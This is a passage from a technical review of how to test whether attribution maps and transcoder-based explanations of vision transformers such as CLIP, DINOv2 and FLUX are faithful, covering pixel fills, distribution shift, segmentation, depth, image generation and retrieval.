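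Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the deleted areas harder to detect. It sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal neighbours by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't easily detect the averaging.

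Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero when they filled the deleted pixels with a fixed colour, and about 0.6 when they used ROAD's fill. With ROAD's fill, retraining also made much less difference to the ranking, so they dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

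ROAD, like ROAR, usually gives an attribution map a better score after it is blurred, even though blurring can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. This is probably because blurring leads to connected areas being deleted, which does more damage than deleting scattered pixels. When they deleted half of each bird photograph at random and retrained, accuracy was 71 per cent with scattered pixels and 28 per cent with a single rectangle. A random control for CLIP's patches should therefore be as clumped as the patches that the attribution selects.

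### How often a fill creates an unfamiliar input

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often different replacements produce unfamiliar inputs, though only for language models. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99 per cent of the original sentences.

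Replacing important words with a mask symbol made 93 to 99 per cent of the altered sentences out-of-distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B used without further training. Deleting the words did so for 20 to 81 per cent, and using natural replacements written by a second language model did so for 1 to 11 per cent.

The choice of fill also affected which attribution methods seemed best. Three models that write replacements gave similar rankings, while the simpler fills agreed poorly with each other. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, all the fills gave similar rankings and almost none of the altered sentences counted as unfamiliar. That may be partly because fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note. CLIP used zero-shot has not been fine-tuned for the task either, so its results may also depend heavily on the fill.

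### The right answer by another route

A high insertion score shows that the model can produce the answer from the restored patches, but not that it uses the same internal features as it does on the full image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call the failure to use the same features "pathway rerouting".

To demonstrate this, they built a method that adjusts a nested set of masks to maximise the insertion score. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.844, against 0.596 for the best existing method they tested. They then ran it on a completely black image, targeting each of the other 999 classes. The masks made the network predict the target class 99.5 per cent of the time. The image contained no evidence for any class, so the masking itself must have created patterns that the network recognised.

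They also tested the internal route in two older, non-transformer networks. For each full image, they removed channels (groups of activations that respond to one pattern) near the end of the network, always choosing the most damaging one next, until the probability of the predicted class had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels set to zero throughout, and computed

ρ = insertion score without the channels / insertion score with them.

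A low ρ means the restored pixels depend on the same channels as the full image. Existing attribution methods had a ρ of roughly 0.34 to 0.46. The optimised masks had a ρ of 0.79 and 0.82 in the two networks, so most of their effect went through other channels. Removing an equal number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, with ρ close to 1.

The test's results depend on the value that replaces the removed channels. Zhang and McMillan used zero because using the average sometimes gave a ρ above 1, meaning that the score rose after the removal. They suspect that the average carries some real feature signal, but they acknowledge that zero can create unnatural internal states. The version for vision transformers, which hides patch tokens instead of channels, was less informative. The optimised masks had a ρ of 0.453, slightly below two ordinary attribution methods at 0.462 and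 0.467.

Blocking changes that moved activations further from their values on the full image largely removed the problem. The restricted method produced the requested class from a black image only 0.1 per cent of the time on DeiT-Small, and its insertion score was still 0.609.

For transcoder attributions, the main risk is again that researchers try many ways of selecting features and keep the one with the best score. A black image is an easy check on such a procedure.

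### Inpainted images as fills

Vi-CD, Žukowska's circuit-tracing method, takes its replacement signals from a copy of each photograph in which software has painted over the main object. For each class, it uses 128 images that the model classifies correctly. It goes through the network's connections one at a time, replacing the original image's signal with the copy's. If the score for the class hardly changes, the replacement stays. The connections that still carry the original signal at the end form the circuit.

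On a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of its connections kept nearly all its accuracy. The best of the faster methods, which estimate each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

The fills are realistic because each one comes from a plausible image of the same scene, but the mixture is still artificial, since no single image would produce the original signal on some connections and the inpainted one on others. Inpainting can also show only the effect of what the software painted over. If the model recognises a cow partly by the grass, the circuit will leave the grass out, because its signal is the same in both images. Žukowska sees this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object, but it's a drawback for a test of faithfulness. A second set of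 images with the cow kept and the grass painted out would help to correct it.

The accuracy test is also fairly easy to pass. It uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score on zebras. The circuits also aren't unique. When Žukowska repeated the search on different images of the same class, the connections common to two circuits made up 60 to 80 per cent of all the connections that appeared in at least one of them. Žukowska attributes this to redundancy in the model, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job. A connection missing from one circuit may therefore still contribute to the model's output.

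An experiment on misleading text provides stronger evidence. Writing the name of another class across a photograph changed CLIP's answer to that class 39.1 per cent of the time. Žukowska found the circuit responsible by comparing images with and without the text, then suppressed the text's signal along it. The rate fell to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. The size of the first fall is weak evidence, because Žukowska chose the strength of the suppression to cut the rate by about 90 per cent. The small loss of accuracy is better evidence, as is the fact that suppressing an equal number of random connections worked much less well.

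### Scores from familiar and shifted images

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares attributions on matched pairs of familiar and shifted image sets. It starts from an existing method that divides an image into regions and selects them one at a time, adding at each step the region that most improves a combined score.

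They added a measure of confidence to that score. It puts random noise into the network's weights, measures how sensitive the answer is to each layer's activations, and favours regions where the pattern of sensitivities is typical of the training images. The table gives the results for a bird classifier. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Images | Insertion: existing method | Insertion: with confidence measure | Deletion: existing method | Deletion: with confidence measure |
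|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 birds (familiar) | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Birds from another collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| CUB-200 birds, distorted | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Objects that are not animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The confidence measure raised every insertion score but hardly narrowed the gap between familiar and shifted images. On distorted images of birds, the insertion score was 48 per cent below the score on familiar images with the measure, compared with 49 per cent below without it. In a second experiment, on object detection, the measure again raised every insertion score but made the deletion score worse in seven of eight comparisons. Favouring regions with a typical response is also risky on unfamiliar images, because the model may have based its answer on a region with an unusual response.

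On unfamiliar images, the existing method's insertion scores got much worse while its deletion scores got slightly better. This is probably because the classifier was less confident on those images, which lowers both curves however good the attribution is. Comparing scores across image sets may therefore be misleading.

Dividing the average insertion score by the probability the model gives its answer on the full image corrects for differences in confidence between images. If the average insertion score is 0.72 on a photograph where CLIP gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.40 on a sketch where it gives 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. When the model still gives the answer a noticeable probability with everything removed, researchers should subtract that probability from both the insertion score and the full-image probability before dividing.

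### Removing features from an image that is already shifted

On shifted images, the choice of average makes a large difference. Suppose the texture feature, which averaged 4.8 on photographs, averages 2.0 on pencil sketches and has a value of 2.1 on one sketch. Replacing this value with the sketch average lowers the "dog" score by 0.1, so the feature hardly matters to this sketch. Replacing it with the photograph average raises the score by 2.7, which makes texture look like strong evidence against "dog".

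If a is the feature's value on this sketch, the fall in the score with the photograph average as the fill is

a − photograph average = (a − sketch average) + (sketch average − photograph average),

which is −2.7 = 0.1 − 2.8. The first term describes this sketch. The second is the same for every sketch and measures the shift itself. In a real network the two effects don't simply add up, because later layers respond nonlinearly, so researchers can't reliably subtract the second one afterwards.

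Filling in removed features with their average over photographs can also make the transcoder look better than it is, because it moves the activations back towards the transcoder's training distribution, where the transcoder is more accurate. The original and replacement models may then agree more closely after the removal than they did on the intact sketch. This is a likely explanation if the flip rate falls as researchers fill in more features.

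Pixel fills have similar problems. An inpainting model trained mostly on photographs may fill a gap in a sketch with photographic texture. ROAD's fill is better because it uses only the sketch's own pixels, but averaging neighbouring pixels can erase thin pencil lines, and the added noise may stand out on blank paper.

The replacement values should come from other images with the same kind of shift, so a sketch gets values from other sketches and a blurred photograph gets values from equally blurred ones. They should also come from the same layer and the same token position, whether that is [CLS] or a patch. For a necessity test, they should come from images for which CLIP gives a different answer. If the original image shows a dog, values from another dog image would put back the evidence that the test removes.

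This approach needs enough shifted images to estimate the average accurately. If the texture feature varies between sketches with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 25 sketches will typically be off by 0.2, which is twice the effect in the example. With 400 sketches, the error falls to 0.05. A handful of unusual medical scans is too few to estimate such a small effect.

Using donor images as replacements requires fewer assumptions than using averages, but more computation. Removing 100 features one at a time from 500 sketches takes 50,000 runs if each feature is replaced with an average, and a million if 20 donors are used for each sketch.

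Shifted fills also hide the effect of anything the shifted images have in common. If the pencil style pushes CLIP towards "dog", replacing one sketch's style features with another sketch's will not reveal it. To measure that effect, researchers can also fill with values from photographs, ideally of the same object, and report the result separately as an effect of the shift. This is easy with blurred images because the clean version of each photograph is available.

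## Segmentation, depth and image generation

When a transcoder replaced the last MLP block's outputs for the patch tokens only, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at exactly 61.65 per cent. Chatzoudis and colleagues got this figure with all three of their activation rules, although the three transcoders reconstruct the patch tokens differently. Accuracy was also identical across the three rules for every other combination of network and image collection. (For ViT-B/16 on COCO, all three gave 43.50 per cent against a stated original of 43.56. Since they agree with each other, the gap probably comes from how the original was measured.)

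The reason, as noted earlier, is that no attention follows the last MLP block, so errors in the patch tokens can't reach [CLS]. This is an inference from the published tables and the architecture, and Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report it. The transcoders' outputs for the patch tokens may still be good, since R-squared at the last block was high. But classification can't test them, and a segmentation or depth model would use these tokens.

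A classification test can reveal some errors made one block earlier, because [CLS] then receives a weighted average of information from the patch tokens. Errors that point in different directions partly cancel in that average. If the errors on 49 patches were independent and equally large, and [CLS] attended to every patch equally, the error in the average would be a seventh the size of the error on one patch. With 196 patches, it would be a fourteenth. This may be one reason why replacing the patch tokens in the last two blocks changed only 2.5 per cent of CLIP's answers, while replacing them in all 12 changed 35.2 per cent.

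### Choosing what to attribute

CLIP gives one label per image, but a segmentation model gives one per pixel. Attributing a segmentation model's output therefore requires choosing which pixels to explain, which quantity to use at each pixel, and how to combine the values across pixels.

The simplest segmentation model is a linear head, which computes a score for each class from each patch token. If x is the token at one patch and w(c) is the head's weight vector for class c, the score is w(c) · x plus a constant. Adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the label, so it's better to attribute the margin between two classes:

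margin = (w(sand) − w(water)) · x + a constant.

A feature that raises both scores equally gets no credit for the margin, as it should.

Depth is less straightforward because a model's estimate can be an average of several possible distances. *Beyond Semantics*, a study of sparse autoencoders in CLIP and other vision transformers, used a depth model that divides the range of distances into 256 bins and gives each bin a probability. The estimate d is the average of the bins' distances, weighted by those probabilities. As the score of a bin with distance b and probability p rises, the estimate changes at a rate of p(b − d). If the edge of a chair is 2 metres away and the wall behind it is 10 metres away, the model might give each distance a probability of 0.5. The estimate would then be 6 metres, where there is no object, and raising the score of the 2-metre bin by 0.1 would lower it by about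 0.2 metres. An attribution for "6 metres" would therefore mix evidence for the chair with evidence for the wall, and separate attributions for the two bins would be clearer.

| Output | Quantity to attribute | What else to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Margin between the top two classes | The patch or region |
| Boundary | Difference in that margin between neighbouring patches | Which side each patch is on |
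| Depth | Estimate in metres, or the score of one bin | The patch, and the bin if there is one |
| Object detection | Score or position of one box | How to match boxes between the two models |
| Image generation | One feature's preactivation, or a value in the generated image | The position and the denoising step |

Combining pixels can hide a failure. Suppose two of an image's 16 patches show a person and the rest show road. The table gives the transcoder's relative squared error on each patch.

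| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 |
| Row 2 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 | person, 0.90 | road, 0.03 |
| Row 3 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 | person, 0.90 | road, 0.03 |
| Row 4 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 | road, 0.03 |

The average error is 0.14. If every patch varied equally, that would correspond to an R-squared of 0.86, which is within the range Chatzoudis and colleagues found on familiar images. Yet the transcoder has lost almost all the information about the person. If the replacement model labels both patches showing the person "road", it still agrees with the original model on 14 of 16 patches. With the same two errors on a grid of 256 patches, the two models would agree on 99.2 per cent of patches.

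Averaging has the same effect on layer shares. If layer 3 has a share of 0.1 on the road patches and 0.8 on the person patches, its average share is 0.19, which is close to its share on the road but far below its share on the person. The published shares for patch tokens are averaged in this way over patches, and also over many images.

### What segmentation and depth use

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on the output tokens of DINOv2. They then trained linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth, and ranked the features by

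importance = average activation × (feature's dictionary direction · head's weight vector).

Because the heads are linear, this gives the exact average contribution of each feature to the reconstructed output. It leaves out the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, up to 12 per cent of the variance. Because it's an average, a feature that matters a great deal for a rare object can also rank low.

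The three tasks relied on largely different features. Classification used the most, which Fel and colleagues say is probably because it has more outputs. All the top 50 segmentation features fired along the edges of objects. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded which features responded. The depth features fell into three main groups: perspective lines, shadows, and changes between coarse and fine texture.

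This suggests that a distribution shift could make a transcoder worse on one task but not another. A pencil sketch keeps outlines but often has no shadows, so a transcoder that handles shadow features badly might still do well on segmentation but badly on depth. Classification results on sketches would be a poor guide to either. These predictions are based on an autoencoder's features and would need testing with transcoders.

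Fel and colleagues also found features that make heat maps misleading. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features fired almost everywhere *except* on the animal. Masking parts of the image showed that these "Elsewhere" features still depend on the animal, because they stop firing when it is removed. Someone who saw only the heat map could wrongly conclude that DINOv2 recognises rabbits by the grass.

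For dense outputs, researchers should distinguish where a feature fires from which part of the image makes it fire. If an attribution traces the label "rabbit" to a patch of grass, they should check whether attention moved the evidence there from elsewhere in the image.

The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has four register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no patch and hold information about the whole image. Hundreds of features fired only on these tokens, and many of the ones they inspected responded to lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A robustness test would include shifts in blur and style. In a network with registers, a test that measures reconstruction error only on [CLS] and the patch tokens could miss the tokens where these shifts are most visible.

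Other features encode position. Three of the DINOv2 features fired across the whole dataset and marked whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Kim, Kim and colleagues also describe position features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Position is probably real evidence for depth, since the bottom of a photograph usually shows ground close to the camera. Subtracting each feature's average over images, as suggested earlier for layer shares, would remove most of this evidence. That is fine for explaining why one photograph's depth estimate differs from others, but not for explaining the whole estimate.

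Features can also match the categories people use without the head depending on them. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on ImageNet activations from DINOv3, a later model in the same family, and compared the features with labelled regions in ADE20K, a scene segmentation dataset. The features matched those regions better than the results of three older methods did on almost every measure. This is encouraging for reusing a dictionary on new images, but a match with human labels is evidence of plausibility. Establishing faithfulness requires changing the features and watching the output.

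### Removing a feature from a segmentation map

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did change the features. Its autoencoder read the activations at layer 11 of a 12-layer DINOv2 network, and a linear head trained on ADE20K labelled the 256 patches of each image. The procedure was as follows:

1. Select some patches, such as those showing sand, and find a feature that is strongly active on them.
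2. Suppress that feature on every patch in the image, and add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back so that nothing else changes.
3. Run the last layer and the segmentation head, neither of them retrained, and compare the new map with the old one.

When the researchers suppressed a sand feature in a beach image, the head relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing a bed feature changed the pillows' label from "bed" to "pillow" and the bedspread's to "table". The rest of the map looked much the same in both cases, so the researchers conclude that the features work independently.

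This is better evidence than a match with labels because it shows that the direction affects the original network's output. But the study gives examples rather than measurements. It doesn't report how many patches outside the region changed, or what happened when the researchers suppressed another feature of similar strength. In one street scene, suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and a van. Without a count over many images, it's hard to tell whether the feature represents vehicles in general or the edit damaged a neighbouring concept.

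The edit also had few ways to cause damage elsewhere. A sand feature is mostly inactive on patches without sand, so suppressing it there has little direct effect. After the edit, the sand patches can affect the others only through one layer of attention, because the head processes each patch separately. The same edit at layer 3 would pass through nine layers of attention, so an unchanged background would be much more impressive.

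The most informative test for a transcoder is to remove the same feature's contribution from an MLP output in both the original model and the replacement model, then compare which patches change label. If sand patches lose their label in both models but sky patches lose theirs only in the original, the replacement model is missing a connection that the original has.

### Patch tokens with very long vectors

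In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens have much longer vectors than the rest. *Beyond Semantics* found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct these high-norm tokens unusually well. For the base version of DINOv2, the autoencoder left 3.9 per cent of the variance unexplained across all tokens, but only 0.1 per cent across the high-norm ones. The figures for CLIP ViT-B/16 were 9.9 and 2.1 per cent.

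A few long vectors can therefore make the average error look low. Suppose an image has 250 ordinary patch tokens with a squared length of 1 and six high-norm tokens with a squared length of 100. If the transcoder's relative squared error is 0.30 on the ordinary tokens and 0.001 on the high-norm tokens, the total squared error is 75 + 0.6 = 75.6, out of a total squared length of 850. The pooled relative error is 0.09, although the error is more than three times as high on nearly every patch that a segmentation head would use. Averaging the relative errors of the individual tokens gives 0.29.

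High-norm tokens are also unstable. The researchers took two overlapping, slightly shifted crops of the same image and measured how far the attention maps moved for the patches in both. The score was 0.61 for ordinary tokens in DINOv2 and 6.96 for high-norm ones. The gap was similar in DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled images (0.38 against 5.97), and smaller in SigLIP2, another model trained on captioned images (3.75 against 7.18). The researchers conclude that even a subtle shift in the surroundings can move the high-norm tokens to other patches.

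An attribution for one of these patches could thus change completely when someone crops the photograph slightly differently. The original model's behavior also changes with the crop, so a faithful transcoder has to reproduce the change. Comparing the original and replacement models on both crops would show whether it does, without labels or unusual images.

The same study also measured how much segmentation and depth estimation worsen when groups of features are removed. It scored each feature by how much it depends on the surrounding context, then removed either the low-scoring features (mostly local detail) or the high-scoring ones (broader context). It measured segmentation quality as the mean overlap between predicted and labelled regions, from 0 to 100, and depth error as the root-mean-square error.

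| Network | Measure | All features | Context features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Segmentation quality | 25.26 | 26.11 | 15.47 |
| DINOv2 | Depth error | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| DeiT3 | Segmentation quality | 26.48 | 26.26 | 8.38 |
| DeiT3 | Depth error | 0.844 | 0.839 | 1.061 |
| SigLIP2 | Segmentation quality | 35.62 | 35.39 | 16.93 |
| SigLIP2 | Depth error | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.921 |

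Removing the local features did much more damage in every case, and the researchers conclude that dense tasks depend mainly on them. That seems likely, but the experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained a new head after each removal, so the results show what information was left in the tokens, not what an existing head had been using. (Retraining causes the same problem in ROAR.) Second, the groups differ in size. In CLIP ViT-B/16, for which the study gives the numbers, the local group had 17,329 features and the context group had 7,247. Removing a random group of matching size would show how much of the damage comes from size alone.

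### Replacing the MLP blocks of an image generator

An image generator produces every part of its output, so an error anywhere can be visible in the image. FLUX.1 [schnell], the generator used in *DifFRACT*, turns random noise into an image in four denoising steps, running the same network at each step. It works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder converts to pixels at the end. The network represents the image as 1,024 vectors and the text prompt as 512. In its first 19 blocks, the image and text vectors go through separate MLPs. *DifFRACT* trained a transcoder for each MLP in the first 16 of these blocks, 32 in total, and left the other three and the 38 later blocks unchanged.

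In the 512-prompt comparison, the final latents of the replacement and original models had an average cosine similarity of 0.784. For an image with that cosine, even the best rescaling of the replacement model's latent would leave 39 per cent of the original latent's squared length unexplained. In the ten image pairs that *DifFRACT* shows, the changes were mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

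Fel and colleagues found that segmentation and depth estimation in DINOv2 depend on details much like these, so the replacement generator may well be least faithful where errors would most affect a dense task. Cosine similarity over the whole latent can't show this. Running the same segmentation model on both sets of images would be an easy way to find out which objects had moved, changed or disappeared.

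The cosine needs a baseline, because image generation amplifies small differences. When the study used its local replacement model for only the first step, the cosine was only 0.985, although that model should match the original exactly apart from rounding. If rounding alone can cause that, some of the drop to 0.784 probably comes from amplification. Adding random noise of the same size as the transcoders' errors to the original MLP outputs would show how much of it does. Giving both models the same latent at every step and comparing them one step at a time would also help, because earlier differences couldn't build up.

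Two other generators had higher cosines, 0.838 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.922 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Stable Diffusion's image transcoders used 867 to 2,986 active features per token, compared with 82 to 605 in FLUX.1 [schnell], and its vectors have only 1,536 dimensions. As in the icon study, having this many active features makes a close fit easier and the explanation less distinctive, so the higher cosine doesn't show that transcoders are more faithful in Stable Diffusion.

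### How much the generator's graphs explain

Each graph in *DifFRACT* explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, not a pixel or an object. For the 51 image features checked, other features accounted for an average of 46 per cent of the preactivation (after subtracting the constant part), and error nodes accounted for 30 per cent. For the 35 text features, the figures were 84 and 3.5 per cent. Some of the error for image features arises because the method also counts features as error if it reached its computation limit before tracing them. Even so, a graph for an image feature should be read as explaining about half of it.

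The text stream's share of the attribution depends heavily on the denoising step. In graphs for 20 image features, it fell from 89.9 per cent at the first step to 5.4 per cent at the last, so an average over the steps would describe neither. The study tested this by suppressing a group of "cat" features in the text stream. This removed the cat from 72 per cent of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. The result is good evidence for the graphs because it confirms a prediction about the generator's behaviour that could easily have failed. Earlier research with other methods had found the same pattern.

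The distribution of MLP inputs also shifts between the first and last steps of generating a single image. *DifFRACT* handles this by giving each transcoder the step as an extra input. When the study retrained some transcoders without this input, the error of a text transcoder at layer 6 roughly doubled, from 0.0088 to 0.0174 of the variance, while the error of the image transcoders hardly changed.

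*DifFRACT* also went further than other vision studies by testing its graphs inside the original model. For each of 86 graphs, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed each one's contribution from the original generator at a single position, and measured how the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.68 for image features, ranging from 0.35 to 0.90 across graphs, and 0.55 for text features.

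There is now some evidence that steps in a vision transcoder's graph exist in the original model. The test compares only the sizes of effects, so it would miss cases where the graph shows one feature supporting another but the first actually suppresses the second. It also can't find steps that the graph leaves out, because both features in every pair came from the graph.

### Measuring damage outside the target

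*DifFRACT* measured the side effects of suppressing features in a way that segmentation studies could copy. It found two features that fire on reflections, one at layer 11 and one at layer 12, and its graphs suggested that the first mostly drove the second. The researchers suppressed each feature separately on 85 images and had an annotator judge the results without knowing which feature had been changed. The water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of the 44 images where suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened or removed the reflection, compared with 18 of 48 for the layer-12 feature. Suppressing two other layer-11 features with about 1 per cent of the main feature's attribution changed none of the 85 images.

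The measurement depends partly on the judge. A vision-language model labelled the same images and found that the layer-11 edit had affected the reflection in 16 cases, not 44. It still rated the surface as intact more often for layer 11 than for layer 12.

A second experiment tried to stop the generator from drawing some objects in their usual colour when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Every method suppressed the same "red" feature and three others, and the methods differed only in how they chose those three. Suppressing features chosen from an attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images, compared with 76.7 per cent for features that tend to fire together with the "red" feature, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features also destroyed the object less often, in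 13.8 per cent of images against 21.7 per cent. When measured with the vision-language model, however, the gap was only 2.5 points, which was also not significant.

The choice based on the graph failed on "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where it destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. The researchers think the model recognises a strawberry partly by its redness. The strength of the edit may also have contributed, because they multiplied each activation by −80, far outside its normal range. An edit that large can destroy an object even when the attribution is right.

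### Tests for dense outputs

The basic test compares the original and replacement models' outputs pixel by pixel. Researchers train a segmentation or depth head on the original model's patch tokens, then run it on the replacement model's tokens. They shouldn't retrain the head on the new tokens, because it could learn to correct the transcoder's errors. For segmentation, they count the pixels on which the two maps agree and calculate the overlap for each class. For depth, they divide the difference between the two estimates by the original estimate, so that a difference of 50 centimetres counts for more at 2 metres than at 20.

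As with classification, this comparison needs no human labels. That is especially useful on blurred images, where nobody can say exactly where an object ends.

Agreement needs separate figures for the places where failures are likely to hide:

- **Boundaries.** Take the patches next to a change of label in the original model's map. Margins are small there, so some flips are normal, and the fair comparison is with boundaries on familiar images.
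- **Small objects.** Group objects by the number of patches they cover, and count an object as lost if none of its patches keeps its label.
- **High-norm tokens.** Report these separately from ordinary patch tokens, in both the error and the agreement.

At the last block, researchers can calculate the damage to each patch directly. If e is the transcoder's error on one patch token, then replacing only this block lowers the margin between the top two classes by

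(w(top class) − w(second class)) · e,

leaving aside the final rescaling. If the margin is 0.8 and this product is 0.3, the top class stays ahead of the second. If the product is 1.1, the order reverses. Drawn as a map, these values show where in the image the transcoder fails, in the part of the network where classification can't reveal it. They also show which errors are harmless to this head, though a depth head may depend on exactly those directions.

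Attribution graphs should keep error nodes separate by position for the same reason. *DifFRACT* sums errors over positions, as it does with features, so errors of +3 on a person and −3 on the road behind cancel to zero. Summing the absolute errors, or mapping them by position, would prevent this.

To test edits, researchers can choose a feature with high attribution for one object in the graph, remove it from both models, and count the changed patches inside and outside the object. Suppose removing a "car" feature from the original model changes 36 of 40 car patches (90 per cent) and 11 of 216 others (5 per cent). If the replacement model gives 90 and 0 per cent, it predicts the intended effect but misses the side effects. The control is a feature that is equally active on the same patches but has low attribution in the graph. Repeating the edit at an early, a middle and a late layer would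 show whether the replacement model still predicts the side effects when attention has more chances to spread them.

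## Retrieval and image similarity

A retrieval system turns a query into a vector and returns the items whose vectors point in the most similar directions. CLIP can find captions for a photograph or photographs for a caption, and a vision-only model such as DINOv2 can find images that resemble a given image.

The model embeds every item in the collection, called the gallery, usually once and in advance. It then embeds the query, computes the query's cosine similarity to each gallery item, and sorts the items by this score. If q and y are the vectors for the query and a gallery item, both scaled to length one, the score is the inner product ⟨q, y⟩.

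### Splitting a similarity score

CLIP's final [CLS] vector is a sum, which *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) writes out as the starting vector plus the outputs of every attention head and MLP block. ViT-B/32 has 25 such vectors if the heads in each layer count as one. Three operations then turn the sum into an embedding:

1. Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant.
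2. A projection turns the 768 numbers into 512.
3. A final rescaling gives the result a length of one.

For any one image, σ is just a number, so the sum survives the first two steps. Let L(cᵢ) be vector i after mean subtraction, weighting and projection, k the projected constant, v the embedding before the final rescaling and t a caption's unit vector. Then

similarity = (⟨L(c₁), t⟩ + … + ⟨L(c₂₅), t⟩) / (σ‖v‖) + ⟨k, t⟩ / ‖v‖.

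*SPARC* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for individual neurons. A cross-layer transcoder can further split the MLP terms by source layer.

The projection discards at least 256 of the 768 directions, so a layer could account for a large share of the last MLP output and still contribute nothing to any similarity score. Layer shares meant to explain retrieval should therefore be computed after the projection.

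The two divisors, σ and ‖v‖, affect the ranking only when a caption is the query, because each image in the gallery has its own divisors. When an image is the query, they are the same for every caption and can't change the order. Suppose two images have inner products of 2.0 and 2.2 with a caption before rescaling, and lengths of 8 and 10. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.22, so the image with the smaller inner product ranks first, and an attribution that ignored length would explain the wrong order.

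MLP transcoders cover only 12 of the 25 vectors. They leave out the starting vector, the 12 attention outputs and the learned constant. This could be a serious gap, because *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) found that the last few attention layers have a large direct effect on CLIP's embedding. It also found heads with specific roles and used them to retrieve images by a chosen property. A transcoder attribution for retrieval should at least report the total for attention alongside the MLP terms, since calculating it takes no extra training.

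When both sides are images, both embeddings are sums, and multiplying them out gives a table with one term for every pair. Here is a small example with two layers:

| | Image 2, layer A | Image 2, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, layer A | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Image 1, layer B | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The similarity is 0.80. Summing across the rows gives layer A of image 1 a contribution of 0.45, and summing down the columns gives layer A of image 2 a contribution of 0.50. Layer A's contribution to the similarity therefore depends on which image it belongs to. For ViT-B/32, the table has 625 terms, excluding the constant, and only 144 of them pair an MLP output from one image with an MLP output from the other.

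### Attributing the margin

Explaining a high score doesn't explain a ranking. Suppose a query has two candidates, and only two layers contribute to their scores.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Layer B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Layer A supplies 80 per cent of the first score and 91 per cent of the second, but it has no direct effect on the order. Layer B alone puts candidate 1 first. (Layer A may still matter indirectly, if layer B uses what layer A wrote.)

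Attribution should therefore explain the margin, ⟨q, y₁ − y₂⟩. Each term of the query's embedding contributes its inner product with y₁ − y₂, so equal support for both candidates cancels. Mao and colleagues prove this for the features of a sparse autoencoder and keep the reconstruction error as a separate term. A transcoder's margin attribution should also include the error term, because an error that is small compared with the score can be large compared with the margin.

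*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) contains a real case of something like layer A. When they explained why DINOv3 rates two photographs of clothes as similar, one of the top features seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background, which almost any two product photographs would share. They suggest correcting for features that are active everywhere, but attributing margins does this automatically to the extent that the candidates share the feature equally.

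A test of faithfulness should compare the original model's first and second results, whether or not either is correct. Mao and colleagues instead compare the best correct match with the highest-scoring wrong one (the hardest negative), which suits their aim of improving retrieval. To explain a whole ranking rather than one pair, researchers can subtract the gallery's average vector from every candidate. This lowers all of a query's scores by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

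### Why larger galleries are harder

Zero-shot classification is retrieval from a small gallery. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Chatzoudis and colleagues, the gallery contained 100 class prompts. The captions for the COCO test images form a gallery of 25,000, and many of these captions describe nearly the same scene.

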